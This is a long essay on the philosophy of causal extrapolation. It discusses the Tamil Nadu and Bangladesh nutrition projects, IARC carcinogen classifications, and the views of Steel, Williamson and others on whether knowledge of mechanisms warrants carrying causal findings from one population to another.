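# Mechanistic knowledge as the warrant for extrapolating causal findings to new populations

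## What it takes to carry a causal finding to a new population

In the study of causes, extrapolation is the inference that a causal relationship found in one group also holds in another. A doctor extrapolates when prescribing a drug that was tested in a trial on other people. Toxicologists reason from rats to humans, governments copy programmes that worked abroad, and engineers who trace a fault in one version of an AI system may assume that the next version fails for the same reason. Medical researchers often discuss extrapolation as external validity or generalisability. A well-run experiment can show that a treatment made a difference to those who took part, but not, by itself, that it will do so for anyone else. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what else one must know to draw that conclusion, and above all about whether one must know how the treatment works.

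### One nutrition programme in two places

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, with credit from the World Bank, began the Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project. At about 9,000 local centres, village women trained by the project weighed young children every month. Children who were severely malnourished or gaining too little weight ate a food supplement at the centre, normally for at least three months, and the worker explained to the mother what had gone wrong. The designers attributed most malnutrition to how families fed and cared for small children, so they intended the food as a short-term remedy and relied on the teaching for lasting change.

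The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) reports a steep fall in malnutrition. In a sample of the centres' records, the share of children who weighed less than 75 per cent of the reference weight for their age fell by 14 to 21 percentage points over periods of five to eight years. The evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to nutrition programmes, chiefly the Tamil Nadu project.

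The estimate is less certain than it looks. There were no clean control areas, so the evaluators based their comparison on other districts, wider trends and the growth of incomes. A national monitoring bureau that surveyed districts with and without the project found that malnutrition fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year in five areas with it and 0.7 points in three without it, though one of those three did better than two of the project areas. White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, remarks that no one has studied the Tamil Nadu project with the rigour that evaluators now expect.

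The Bank still took the design to Bangladesh. The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project began in 1995, cost about $66 million and had reached 59 of the country's 480 sub-districts when it closed in 2002. Over 90 per cent of the children in the project's areas went to at least some of the weighings, yet they ended up hardly better nourished than children elsewhere. White, who led the Bank's own evaluation, compiled several teams' results in the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005). The charity Save the Children found in 2002 that 11 per cent of children were severely malnourished in the project's areas and 12 per cent outside them; for moderate malnutrition the figures were 35 and 36 per cent. Researchers working for the planning ministry found no difference. The Bank's evaluators built a better-matched comparison group from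 a national survey and put the final difference at 1.2 percentage points for moderate malnutrition and 0.2 points for severe. The project had aimed to cut moderate malnutrition by a quarter and severe malnutrition by two-fifths. Nutrition improved in the project's areas, but it also improved across the country, which White attributes to larger rice harvests, higher incomes and cheaper rice.

The design failed in the new setting partly because families diverted the food. In the Bank's survey data, 32 per cent of women said they had shared their supplement, and many who kept it ate it in place of other food. At least half the women and a quarter of the children ate the supplement at home, against the project's rules. In Tamil Nadu, workers fed children at the centre, and the evaluators there thought diversion was small, although they inferred this from the design and had little direct data.

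The project also taught the wrong people, or too few of the right ones, because its counsellors focused on mothers. White notes that in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and that when a woman lives with her mother-in-law, the older woman runs the domestic side of the household. In the more conservative districts, women who lived with their mothers-in-law took part less. One group told the investigators that "when our mothers-in-law have passed then perhaps we will do these things". *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, a companion study by the World Bank, calls the concentration on mothers a weak link in the causal chain.

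These household explanations became familiar to philosophers when Nancy Cartwright used the case in a presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, and Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, retell it in much the same way. The evaluators ranked the causes differently in the World Bank's 2005 assessment, where the two main reasons are poor implementation, notably the training of village workers, and mothers' lack of resources. When the evaluators showed ten workers sample growth charts, none recognised the one for a child who was growing adequately. About 70 per cent of the children who qualified for food did not get it. Women could not always act on what they learned. In the project's areas, 94 per cent said they knew to avoid hard work during pregnancy, but 53 per cent avoided it. Workers in Tamil Nadu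 had 60 days of training before they started. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, attributes the success there to managers getting recruitment, training, supervision, targeting and record-keeping right at the same time, rather than to any one factor.

All of these explanations came after the programme fell short, and most came from one team. Several rest on survey data, and they are plausible together, but the 2005 assessment contains no estimate of how much of the shortfall each accounts for. The popular account, in which a proven programme failed because of Bangladeshi family life, is simpler than the evidence supports.

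### Source, target and mechanism

In this case, the villages of Tamil Nadu were the source population, the group in which evaluators made the causal finding, and the villages of Bangladesh were the target population, the group to which the Bank wished to apply it. A target population can also be in the same country as the source, or even within the original study. Howick and colleagues count as a target any population other than the study population taken as an average, including single patients and subgroups within a trial.

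A mechanism consists of the organised parts and activities through which a cause produces its effect. Philosophers define the word in several competing ways, but the differences hardly matter here. In the nutrition projects the mechanism ran roughly as follows: a worker weighs a child and reads the growth chart correctly; she admits the child to feeding or advises the mother; the child eats the supplement on top of ordinary meals, or the mother changes what she does at home; the child gains weight. Howick and colleagues think it unlikely that the relevant biology differed much between the two places. A child who eats more will gain weight in either. The projects differed earlier in the chain, in whether the worker chose the right child and whether that child ate the food. Whether "the same mechanism" operated in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh therefore depends on how much of the chain one counts.

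The least demanding way to extrapolate is simple induction, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's work and draws out an awkward feature of this rule. It is easier to apply the less one knows, because someone who knows almost nothing about either population knows of no relevant differences between them and may therefore extrapolate freely. Howick and colleagues add that nobody practises the rule in its pure form, since nobody assumes by default that a drug will do in a person what it does in a plant. People always make some judgement of similarity first, and they cannot get that judgement from the rule.

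In Bangladesh, there were specific reasons for doubt before the project began. A 1985 Bank study had described malnutrition there as essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, and had given nutrition education a single paragraph. While the project was being prepared, British aid officials asked for a better understanding of the causes of malnutrition in the country before anyone designed a large intervention. Even simple induction, strictly applied, would have warranted a pause.

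### When an average misleads inside a trial

A trial's overall result may not hold even for some groups of patients within the trial. Howick and colleagues give an example from the European Carotid Surgery Trial, drawing on a 1995 reanalysis by the physician Peter Rothwell. The trial tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation in which surgeons try to prevent strokes by clearing fatty deposits from the artery in the neck that supplies the brain. Over all patients, the operation appeared to increase mortality by about 0.5 per cent, but Rothwell found that it benefited patients whose artery had narrowed severely.

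Invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose that one patient in five has a severely narrowed artery, that the operation lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in those patients, and that it raises the risk by 3 points in everyone else. An average effect is the sum of the effects in each type of patient, each multiplied by that type's share of the whole:

(0.2 × −10) + (0.8 × 3) = +0.4 points.

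A surgeon who read only this average would refuse the operation to the patients it would help. In a hospital where half the patients have severe narrowing, the average is (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 3) = −3.5 points, a clear benefit, although the operation affects each type of patient exactly as before. If two populations differ only in their mix of types, counting the patients of each type corrects the error, provided one knows which types to count. Counting does not help if patients of the same type respond differently in the new population.

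Knowing which types of patient to count can be difficult. A subgroup contains fewer patients than the whole trial, and an analyst who tries enough divisions will find a striking difference by chance. In this case, some knowledge of how the operation works supports the division, because surgery puts every patient at risk, while its potential benefit depends on how dangerous the narrowing was.

The Bangladesh project showed a similar pattern, although its average effect was near zero. Among children who received the supplement, the severely malnourished gained weight but the mildly malnourished did not. The project's entry rules admitted many children who were not malnourished, and White concludes that the average effect would have been larger if the workers had concentrated on the worst cases.

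### Steel's two demands

Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) gave the philosophical debate much of its present shape. He places two demands on any account of extrapolation.

An account of extrapolation must escape what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can learn only a limited amount by studying the target directly. For example, researchers are not allowed to run a trial in which people swallow a suspected carcinogen. To justify the inference, they have to show that source and target are alike in the respects that matter to the causal relationship. The difficulty is showing this "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target", because if they already knew it, they would not need to study the source.

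The Bank's planners could have learned the project's effect in Bangladesh by running a trial there, but then the results from Tamil Nadu would have been redundant. They could also have asked who does the shopping in Bangladesh. They would then have learned something about the target population without learning the project's effect, and much of the later argument is about whether such partial knowledge can ever be enough to justify extrapolation.

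Steel also requires an account of extrapolation to work even when source and target differ in causally relevant ways. Rats differ from people, and one labour market from another, in characteristics that almost certainly affect the relationships under study, so a rule that permitted extrapolation only between perfectly matched populations would permit almost none. Trott points out that simple induction also handles such differences poorly, because it offers no guidance once someone has reason to suspect one.

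The two demands are in tension because an account needs information about the target to handle differences between populations, but the more information it needs, the closer it comes to the extrapolator's circle.

### Existence, direction and size

How much information one needs depends on what one wants to claim about the target population. The weakest claim is that the treatment has some effect there. A stronger claim gives the effect's direction, whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome, and the strongest gives its size. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. In the carotid trial, surgery affected both patients with severe narrowing and the rest, but in opposite directions, so a reader who assumed a common direction would have been wrong about one of the groups.

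Steel's main example, the carcinogenic effect of aflatoxins, falls in between. Aflatoxins are poisons from moulds that grow on food crops, and they cause cancer in rats. The amount of the compound that binds to DNA, one sign of the damage, was greater in human cells than in rat cells. Trott suggests that one might therefore treat the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans, which would establish the existence and direction of the human effect but put no upper limit on its size. He acknowledges that the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells in living rats, which may account for some of the difference.

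On this scale, the Bangladesh project failed less completely than its reputation suggests. If the World Bank's own estimates are right, the programme still reduced malnutrition there, so the existence and direction of the effect carried over from Tamil Nadu, but its size did not. Size mattered most for a government with a budget. In simulations for the Bank's companion study, a plain rice ration for families with children would have saved lives at about $2,000 each, half what the project spent per life saved.

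Several philosophers of science and some influential advocates of evidence-based medicine hold that an extrapolation is warranted only to the extent that the source and target populations share the relevant mechanism. In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, investigators learn the mechanism in the source and then compare it with the target only at the stages most likely to differ. Researchers who work with causal diagrams propose stating where the two populations may differ and then, if the diagram allows it, deriving a formula for the effect in the target. Howick and colleagues reply that knowledge of mechanisms is too often incomplete or mistaken to serve as a general warrant, and that it is most useful as a warning against particular extrapolations. Defenders of simple induction put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the new population is different. Steel's critics and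 defenders disagree about whether partial knowledge of a target can break the extrapolator's circle.

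## The view that shared mechanisms must be established first

The argument for requiring a shared mechanism starts from a general thesis about causal claims in medicine, which Williamson and the philosopher Federica Russo proposed in 2007 and Williamson defends in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019). They argue that to establish such a claim, one normally has to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation.

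"Correlated" and "establish" have strict meanings here. A and B are correlated if they remain statistically dependent after controlling for C, the set of factors that might be linked to both: P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C). Researchers have established a claim when they can treat it as evidence for further claims, which requires high confidence and good reason to expect that later findings will not overturn it. They must establish that a mechanism exists, but can sometimes do so without knowing its details.

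A correlation alone does not establish causation, because chance, bias or an unsuspected common cause can produce one. Williamson's example is a review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer of whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study had found a correlation between the longest call times and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had confirmed it. Because the evidence for a mechanism was weak, the reviewers thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, though they did not rule out a causal link. A mechanism alone is not enough either, because a second mechanism may cancel its effect.

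### How similarity makes up for a missing study

Researchers can usually run good experiments in the source population. These experiments establish that the cause and effect are correlated and, often with the help of laboratory work, that a mechanism, M, connects them. The correlation and the mechanism together establish the causal claim in the source population.

Researchers extrapolate when studies of the effect in the target population are weak or missing. They may still be able to establish that some mechanism, M′, leads from the cause to the effect there, for example by examining tissue or tracing what the body does with a chemical. They must also establish that M′ resembles the source mechanism, M, in the respects that matter. If it does, the causal finding in the source becomes evidence for a correlation in the target, since a mechanism that raises the risk of cancer in mice will probably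 raise it in people who have the same mechanism. Combined with whatever human studies exist, this evidence may be enough to establish the correlation. Researchers can then infer causation in the target from the correlation and the mechanism together, by the same rule they used in the source.

Williamson argues that this reasoning escapes the extrapolator's circle because no step assumes the conclusion. A toxicologist can find out how human cells process a chemical without first knowing whether it causes cancer in people.

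Williamson contrasts his scheme with one that he thinks evidence-based medicine implies, in which high-quality clinical studies establish the effect in the source population and lower-quality studies in the target need only be consistent with it. For example, a large trial might show that a drug prevents strokes in middle-aged men, while the only data on elderly women come from a small study without random assignment. Doctors would not accept such a study as proof that the drug works in men, so if they accept it as grounds for extending the trial's result to elderly women, they are applying a lower standard to the target than to the source. Williamson says that the extrapolator's "standards are slipping". He adds that weak studies are poor at revealing whether two populations differ, so people who extrapolate this way will make many mistakes.

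Williamson sketched this opposing scheme himself rather than taking it from a published guideline, so the criticism may not apply to what doctors do. A defender could also reply that the trial in men counts as evidence alongside the small study. But the trial counts only if there is some reason to think it relevant to elderly women, and the small study's consistency with it is a poor reason, because a small study can be consistent with benefit, harm and no effect.

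### Cancer classifications

IARC regularly has to decide whether something that causes cancer in animals also causes it in people. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, describe its procedure. Separate subgroups of experts rate the evidence from studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and research on mechanisms. The whole working group then places the substance in a category: Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably), 2B (possibly) or 3 (not classifiable). The category reflects how strong the evidence is that the substance raises the risk of cancer, not how much it raises the risk.

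Before 1991 the agency reserved Group 1 for substances with sufficient evidence from human studies. Since then it has also admitted substances with sufficient evidence from animal studies if there is strong evidence that they act in exposed humans through "a relevant mechanism of carcinogenicity".

Benzo[a]pyrene is the best case for Williamson's scheme. It forms when organic material burns incompletely, and it occurs in tobacco smoke, coal tar and some foods. IARC's *Benzo[a]pyrene* (2012) placed it in Group 1, although no human study had measured both exposure to benzo[a]pyrene itself and cancer. In mice, researchers had traced how the body converts the chemical into compounds called diolepoxides, which bind to DNA. The damage leads to characteristic mutations in a gene called Kras, and the animals' lung tumours contained these mutations. Researchers found several of the same stages in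 people, whose bodies also convert benzo[a]pyrene into diolepoxides that bind to DNA. They measured one of the resulting DNA compounds in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. Lung tumours from non-smokers who had breathed coal smoke contained similar mutations in the human version of the gene.

Williamson's reading, that the experts here inferred a human correlation from an animal experiment and a shared mechanism, is plausible but a little too simple. Sweeps and coke-oven workers inhale mixtures that contain benzo[a]pyrene, and the philosopher Jeremy Howick cites soot as a cause of scrotal cancer that was established long before anyone understood benzo[a]pyrene's role. The experts therefore knew something about cancer in exposed people, even if they could not isolate one chemical's contribution. Their stated rationale is also more cautious than Williamson's account. In the passage that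 Wilde and Parkkinen quote, the experts wrote that the mechanistic evidence lent "biological plausibility" to the classification, not that it established a correlation in humans.

Knowledge of mechanisms blocked the extrapolation from rats to humans for d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel oil. The compound causes cancer in male rats, and there were no human studies. Williamson reports that the rats' kidney damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, so the experts did not consider the compound an established human carcinogen.

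IARC twice changed its cancer rating for DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. By 1982 researchers had established that it causes cancer in animals. In 2000 a working group lowered the rating for humans because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise through the multiplication of peroxisomes, small compartments inside cells, which the group considered irrelevant to people. By 2011 researchers had evidence of other pathways from DEHP to cancer, some of them relevant to humans, and another working group raised the rating again. Williamson points out that the ratings followed the evidence about mechanisms, which a ranking based on clinical studies cannot explain. He is right about why the ratings changed, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate, since IARC reversed its decision without learning whether DEHP causes cancer in people. The 2000 group also made the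 understandable mistake of treating the one mechanism it knew well as the only one that mattered.

A later reclassification has weakened the support that Williamson drew from acrylonitrile, a raw material for textile fibres and plastics. In 1987 IARC considered it an established carcinogen in rats and a likely one in humans. Further human studies then suggested that smoking explained the earlier correlations in people, and the agency became more doubtful. In 1998 it classified acrylonitrile in Group 2B (IARC, *Talc and Acrylonitrile*, 2025). Williamson interprets the new studies as casting doubt on both the human correlation and the similarity between rats and people. In June 2024, however, an IARC working group moved acrylonitrile to Group 1 because there was now sufficient evidence that it causes lung cancer in humans, mainly from studies of workers who produced or used it (IARC, 2024).

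The rat studies had therefore correctly indicated a hazard to humans. The experts of 1998 may still have been right to withhold judgement on the evidence they had, but human studies later showed that the doubt about the similarity between rats and humans was misplaced. By 2024 the evidence about mechanisms was also strong, but it came from experimental systems, so it would not have been enough for a Group 1 classification without the studies of workers.

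Two recent classifications show how much the source of mechanistic evidence can matter. In November 2023, scientists meeting at IARC placed PFOA, an industrial chemical used to make non-stick coatings, in Group 1, based on sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans. Another group assessed the weedkiller atrazine in 2025. The results table from IARC (2025) lists sufficient evidence in animals, limited evidence in humans for one type of lymphoma, and strong mechanistic evidence, but from experimental systems. *IARC Monographs evaluation of the carcinogenicity of Atrazine, Alachlor and Vinclozolin* (2025) reports that atrazine was placed in Group 2A.

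This is closer to Williamson's view than to simple induction. Strict simple induction would mean classing every animal carcinogen as a human one unless there were a specific reason for doubt, whereas the agency withholds its highest category until it has evidence from people. But its rule requires only that a substance act in humans through "a relevant mechanism", so a chemical could qualify even if that mechanism differed from the one that caused cancer in the animals.

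### Masking

A shared mechanism does not guarantee a shared effect. Suppose a chemical causes 8 extra cases of a disease per 100 individuals through a mechanism that works identically in the source and target populations. If the target has a second mechanism by which the chemical prevents 8 cases per 100, the net effect there is zero. Philosophers call this masking. Something similar happened in Bangladesh when women ate the food supplement instead of other food.

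Williamson illustrates masking with the work of the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow, who reported in 1913 that dietary cholesterol led to atherosclerosis in rabbits. Atherosclerosis is the thickening and hardening of the artery walls that underlies much heart disease. Williamson judges that by 1933 Anitschkow had compelling evidence that the relationship held in rabbits and that the mechanism responsible also occurred in humans. Some other animals, such as rats, could eat cholesterol without developing the disease. A 1951 review reported the same of dogs.

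One explanation is that some species that do not live on plants have a counteracting mechanism. If humans also had it, dietary cholesterol could be harmless to them even if they shared the rabbits' mechanism. Anitschkow could not rule this out, and Williamson concludes that scientists were right not to treat Anitschkow's experiments as establishing the claim about humans. An extrapolation can succeed only if the two populations have a similar whole set of mechanisms affecting the outcome.

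This makes the requirement much harder to meet, because researchers can establish that a particular mechanism exists in humans but cannot search for every mechanism that might oppose it. A partial comparison badly misled the researchers who tested TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. They tested it on monkeys whose receptor was identical to the human one in the part outside the cell. In 2006 six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in the monkeys, and their immune systems reacted catastrophically. Parkkinen and Williamson (2020), in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, cite a likely explanation: the type of cell that drove the reaction carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys, so the drug could act through an additional mechanism in people.

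A counteracting mechanism in the source can also hide an effect that would occur in the target. Compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs now known as statins, blocks an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. The biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated it in 1972. When they gave it to rats, cholesterol in the blood hardly changed, and Sankyo nearly abandoned the drug. Endo kept studying it and found that rat livers respond by producing more of the enzyme, which cancels the effect. He expected the drug to work in species that do not compensate in this way, and it did in dogs and monkeys. Simple induction from the rats would have ended the development of a useful drug, but knowing the mechanism gave Endo a reason to try other animals. As Parkkinen and Williamson note, however, the results in dogs and monkeys justified only testing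 the drug in people, not concluding that it would work in them.

### Showing similarity without the details

Williamson does not require anyone to map both mechanisms. Steel's comparative process tracing is one way to show that the mechanisms are alike, and Parkkinen and Williamson describe others that need less detail.

Researchers can appeal to evolutionary relatedness to argue that humans share a trait with a laboratory animal. If many of the animal's relatives have the trait, their common ancestor probably had it. If humans descend from that ancestor too, they have probably inherited some version of the trait, because evolution modifies what is already there and each intermediate form has to survive. This reasoning works best for components of a mechanism. Even yeast has two counterparts of the human gene for the enzyme that statins block. In 2013 researchers tested four statins on yeast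 strains, including one engineered to carry the human gene, and found that the cells compensated by making many related genes more active. Experiments on human cells confirmed this. But yeast has no arteries, so the result is only indirect evidence about heart disease. Relatedness also does little to rule out masking, because humans may have inherited a component and later acquired something that counteracts it.

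Finding the same result in many species is a different kind of evidence. Every laboratory animal differs from humans in ways that could make a result misleading, but distantly related animals are unlikely to all give the same misleading result. If a chemical has the same effect in a varied group of species, a quirk of one species probably does not explain it. Researchers must also account for the exceptions, since a species that does not respond may have a mechanism that masks the effect and that humans share. By this reasoning, the cholesterol hypothesis grew stronger as experimenters reproduced Anitschkow's result in many other species, before anyone knew the details of the disease and before there were large studies of cholesterol and heart disease in people.

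Enumeration is the least demanding strategy. Researchers count the species in which the effect has appeared and expect it in humans too, without trying to choose species that differ or to explain exceptions. Parkkinen and Williamson consider this risky but include it among the strategies for extrapolation.

### Whether the requirement excludes anything

Because this list is so broad, Williamson's view avoids some counterexamples. The philosopher Francesco Guala has described how economists applied findings from laboratory auctions to sales of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico while leaving large parts of the mechanism unexamined. Williamson replies that his scheme permits this, since it requires only that the mechanisms be similar, not that anyone trace them. But the requirement may then be empty, because every successful extrapolation would meet it.

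The requirement that shared mechanisms be established first demands very little if enumeration can satisfy it. Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in mice, rats and hamsters and nobody knows how. A toxicologist who counts these results and expects tumours in people may add that a shared mechanism is the best explanation of the pattern. Parkkinen and Williamson describe the simple induction as coming first and the similarity of mechanisms as following from it. In that case, the toxicologist has extrapolated by something very close to simple induction and drawn a conclusion about mechanisms only afterwards.

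Simple induction also rules out extrapolating the d-limonene finding, because the protein involved is found only in male rats, which is a specific reason for doubt. The case therefore does not restore the difference between the two views.

A test of robustness excludes more extrapolations. D-limonene would fail it if it caused cancer only in male rats. Agreement between the rat and mouse results for DEHP is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two species are closely related and may mislead in the same way. Benzo[a]pyrene passes easily because it has caused tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. But someone who rejects any requirement about mechanisms could adopt the same test and refuse to extrapolate from too narrow a range of animals.

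Wilde and Parkkinen avoid this problem by treating robustness only as support for the extrapolation. They argue that results found in eight species are less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one animal, which makes extrapolating from the shared mechanism more reliable. In their view, evidence from people's own cells and tumours is still needed to establish that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans. Their position therefore excludes a chemical with the same animal results but no such human evidence. It is less clear that robustness removes the worry about masking. If eight species lack a counteracting mechanism, humans probably lack it too, but the cholesterol experiments show that species can differ in this respect.

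It is also unclear how firmly researchers must know the mechanism in the target. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, raises this problem for causal claims in general, using the example of smoking. The Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, when the mechanism was plausible but not established. If causal claims require an established mechanism, the physicians had not shown that smoking causes lung cancer, though most people think they had. The philosopher Donald Gillies proposes that a plausible mechanism is enough if background knowledge supports it. Wilde objects that defenders of the thesis would then lose one of their main reasons for it, which is that a causal claim explains an illness by identifying a mechanism that really exists.

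Gillies's weaker standard works better for smoking than for extrapolation. Epidemiologists had already observed the correlation between smoking and cancer in people, so they needed the mechanism only to help rule out other explanations. In an extrapolation, researchers have not observed the correlation in the target population and need the mechanism to help them infer it. If a plausible mechanism were enough for that, many animal carcinogens would count as human carcinogens, because it is rarely hard to describe how a chemical that harms one mammal might harm another.

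Wilde suggests a compromise in which researchers may establish a causal claim on the basis of a plausible mechanism, and in doing so establish that the mechanism exists. Whatever its merits for smoking, this compromise cannot help Williamson's scheme, which uses the target mechanism as a premise. Researchers who infer the mechanism from the causal claim cannot then use it to support that claim. They need evidence about the target that does not depend on the effect they are trying to predict, such as the altered DNA in the chimney sweeps. Parkkinen and Williamson accept much of this when they write that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish the similarity. Counting species is the least direct way to establish it.

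## Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Steel's comparative process tracing directly tests how similar two mechanisms are at selected stages. Investigators first learn the mechanism in the source population by process tracing. They work out what traces each stage would leave if it were operating, preferably traces that nothing else would leave, and look for them. They then compare the source and target populations at the stages where a difference is most likely and would change the result. The more alike the populations are at those stages, the stronger the grounds for extrapolating.

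Investigators need background knowledge to choose which stages to compare. Toxicologists concentrate on metabolism, the chemical changes a body makes to a substance, because species often metabolize the same chemical differently and these changes often determine whether it causes cancer. Comparing only some stages makes the method practical, but an investigator who does not suspect a difference at one stage will not check it, and may be wrongly reassured by matches at the others.

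### One late stage in place of many

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out Steel's reasoning with a chain in which a cause, C, leads to an outcome, Y, through five intermediate stages:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

Suppose that investigators have traced this chain in rats and suspect that people differ at Z or E. Examining every stage in people would recreate the extrapolator's circle, so Steel proposes to look at E alone. If changing C changes E in people, any differences from rats at X, A, Z or B do not block C's influence on E. If changing C does not change E, the chain is broken somewhere, and for this purpose it does not matter where.

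This works only if E is a bottleneck, a stage through which every influence of C on Y must pass. If C can also affect Y through another stage, Q, that bypasses E, people could get cancer through Q even if E did not respond at all. Or E might respond as it does in rats while Q prevented as many cancers as E caused, a case of masking. IARC's experts in effect mistook a stage for a bottleneck when they lowered their rating of DEHP in 2000.

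The last step, from E to Y, must also work in the target, because a comparison at E doesn't test what happens afterwards. Steel therefore prefers to compare stages close to the outcome, which leaves less to assume. Critics object that human evidence so close to the outcome may make the rat study redundant.

In *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) summarises the theorem Steel uses to state the inference for causes that raise the outcome. A mechanism is positively consonant if its routes do not push the outcome in opposite directions. A disrupting factor blocks every route from the cause to the outcome in the individuals who have it. Under the theorem, if the mechanism is positively consonant and at least some members of the target population have the mechanism without a disrupting factor, the cause raises the outcome in that population.

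A little arithmetic shows why "at least some" is enough. Let p be the share of people in whom the mechanism is intact and e the amount by which the cause raises their risk. Everyone else is unaffected, so the average effect is

(p × e) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p × e,

which is above zero whenever p and e are. If a chemical causes 2 extra cancers per 100 in the tenth of the population who are susceptible, it causes 0.2 per 100 overall. A toxicologist does not have to show that everyone is susceptible. But suppose that the chemical also prevents 1 cancer per 100 among the other nine-tenths. The average is then (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.7 per 100, and the conclusion is false. The assumption of consonance therefore does much of the work. In Russo's summary, investigators know that the mechanism is consonant in rats, but the arithmetic concerns people, so they also need some reason to think that people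 have no opposing route.

Because the theorem leaves both p and e unknown, it can establish the existence and direction of an effect but not its size. Russo adds that it does not identify the mechanism in the target either, since different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. A regulator could decide whether to limit aflatoxin in food without this information, but a researcher who wanted to prevent the cancers with a drug that blocks one particular stage would need to know the mechanism.

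### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, which cause liver cancer in rats. Experimenters did not find the same effect in mice. Such disagreements are fairly common. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, report that about 75 per cent of the chemicals that cause cancer in one of the species they compared (rats, mice and hamsters) also do so in a second. Simple induction could not settle whether aflatoxins endanger people, because the rat results suggested that they do and the mouse results suggested that they do not.

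Studies of people had already found that liver cancer was more common among those exposed to aflatoxin B1, a particularly potent type, but many of these populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. According to Khosrowi, the link with aflatoxin remained after researchers allowed for hepatitis infection, but it was still only an association.

The liver processes many foreign chemicals in two phases. In phase I, enzymes alter the molecule. Aflatoxin B1 causes cancer only after these enzymes turn it into a highly reactive compound called an epoxide. In phase II, other enzymes attach another molecule to the product, which usually makes it less harmful and easier to excrete. How dangerous aflatoxin is to an animal depends largely on how much of the epoxide escapes phase II.

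In Steel's account, which Trott quotes, phase I was similar in mice, rats and humans but faster in mice, so a researcher who compared only this stage would have expected mice to be at least as vulnerable as rats. At phase II, however, mice detoxified aflatoxin extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not. The phase II comparison therefore favoured the rat as a model for humans.

Epoxide that escapes phase II binds to DNA at the base guanine, forming complexes called DNA adducts. Cells with these adducts mutate unusually often, and the characteristic mutation replaces a guanine–cytosine pair with an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found this mutation in living rats and in several kinds of cell grown in the laboratory, including human cells. They also found it in the activated oncogenes (genes that can drive tumour growth) of rats that had received aflatoxin, but not in those of rats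 that had received none.

Adduct formation is a good stage to compare because adducts form only from the epoxide that phase II fails to remove. The number of adducts therefore reflects the combined result of both phases, even if the investigator knows little about the enzymes. The human evidence is weaker because it comes from cells in a dish, which may not process a chemical as a whole liver does.

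Adducts also lead to tumours less reliably than the chain suggests. Researchers gave rats a potent anti-inflammatory drug along with a dose of aflatoxin that caused liver cancer in nearly all rats not given the drug. The treated rats developed no liver cancer, but they still had adducts. Comparing only adducts between two populations would miss a difference of this kind. The higher rate of liver cancer among people exposed to aflatoxin is some evidence that adducts lead to tumours in humans too.

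### Which similarities count as evidence

In 2010 Steel restated his account as a theory of argument by analogy, using diagrams called chain graphs. Most causal diagrams contain only arrows, which run from causes to effects, but chain graphs can also contain plain lines. Shpitser explains in *Segregated Graphs and Marginals of Chain Graph Models* that this lets them represent symmetric relationships alongside causal ones. Comparisons between species need both kinds of relationship. For example, knowledge of a rat's enzymes is informative about a person's, and vice versa, but an arrow between them would be wrong because neither causes the other.

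Whether a comparison at one stage supports a conclusion about the outcome depends partly on the Markov condition. Roughly, this means that two parts of a graph are informative about each other only by way of the parts that connect them. In the simple chain C → E → Y, anyone who already knows the state of E learns nothing more about Y by finding out about C:

P(Y | E, C) = P(Y | E).

This is the bottleneck requirement in terms of probability. A late stage can stand in for all the earlier ones if they make no further difference to the outcome once its state is known. If C can also affect Y through Q, the equation generally fails, and E alone is not enough.

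Steel's other concern is with spurious analogies, in which two populations look alike for different reasons. Rats exposed to aflatoxin get liver cancer and so do people, but hepatitis B might be responsible for the human cases. To guard against this, investigators look for what Steel calls fingerprints, traces that the suspected mechanism leaves and other causes do not. The strength of such evidence depends on the ratio

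P(trace | mechanism operating) / P(trace | mechanism not operating).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a raised rate of liver cancer has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if aflatoxin is acting on a population and a 60 per cent chance if it is not, because hepatitis is common. The ratio is 1.5, so the raised rate is only weak evidence that aflatoxin is acting. If a particular pattern of mutations has the same 90 per cent chance when aflatoxin is acting but only a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the ratio is 18.

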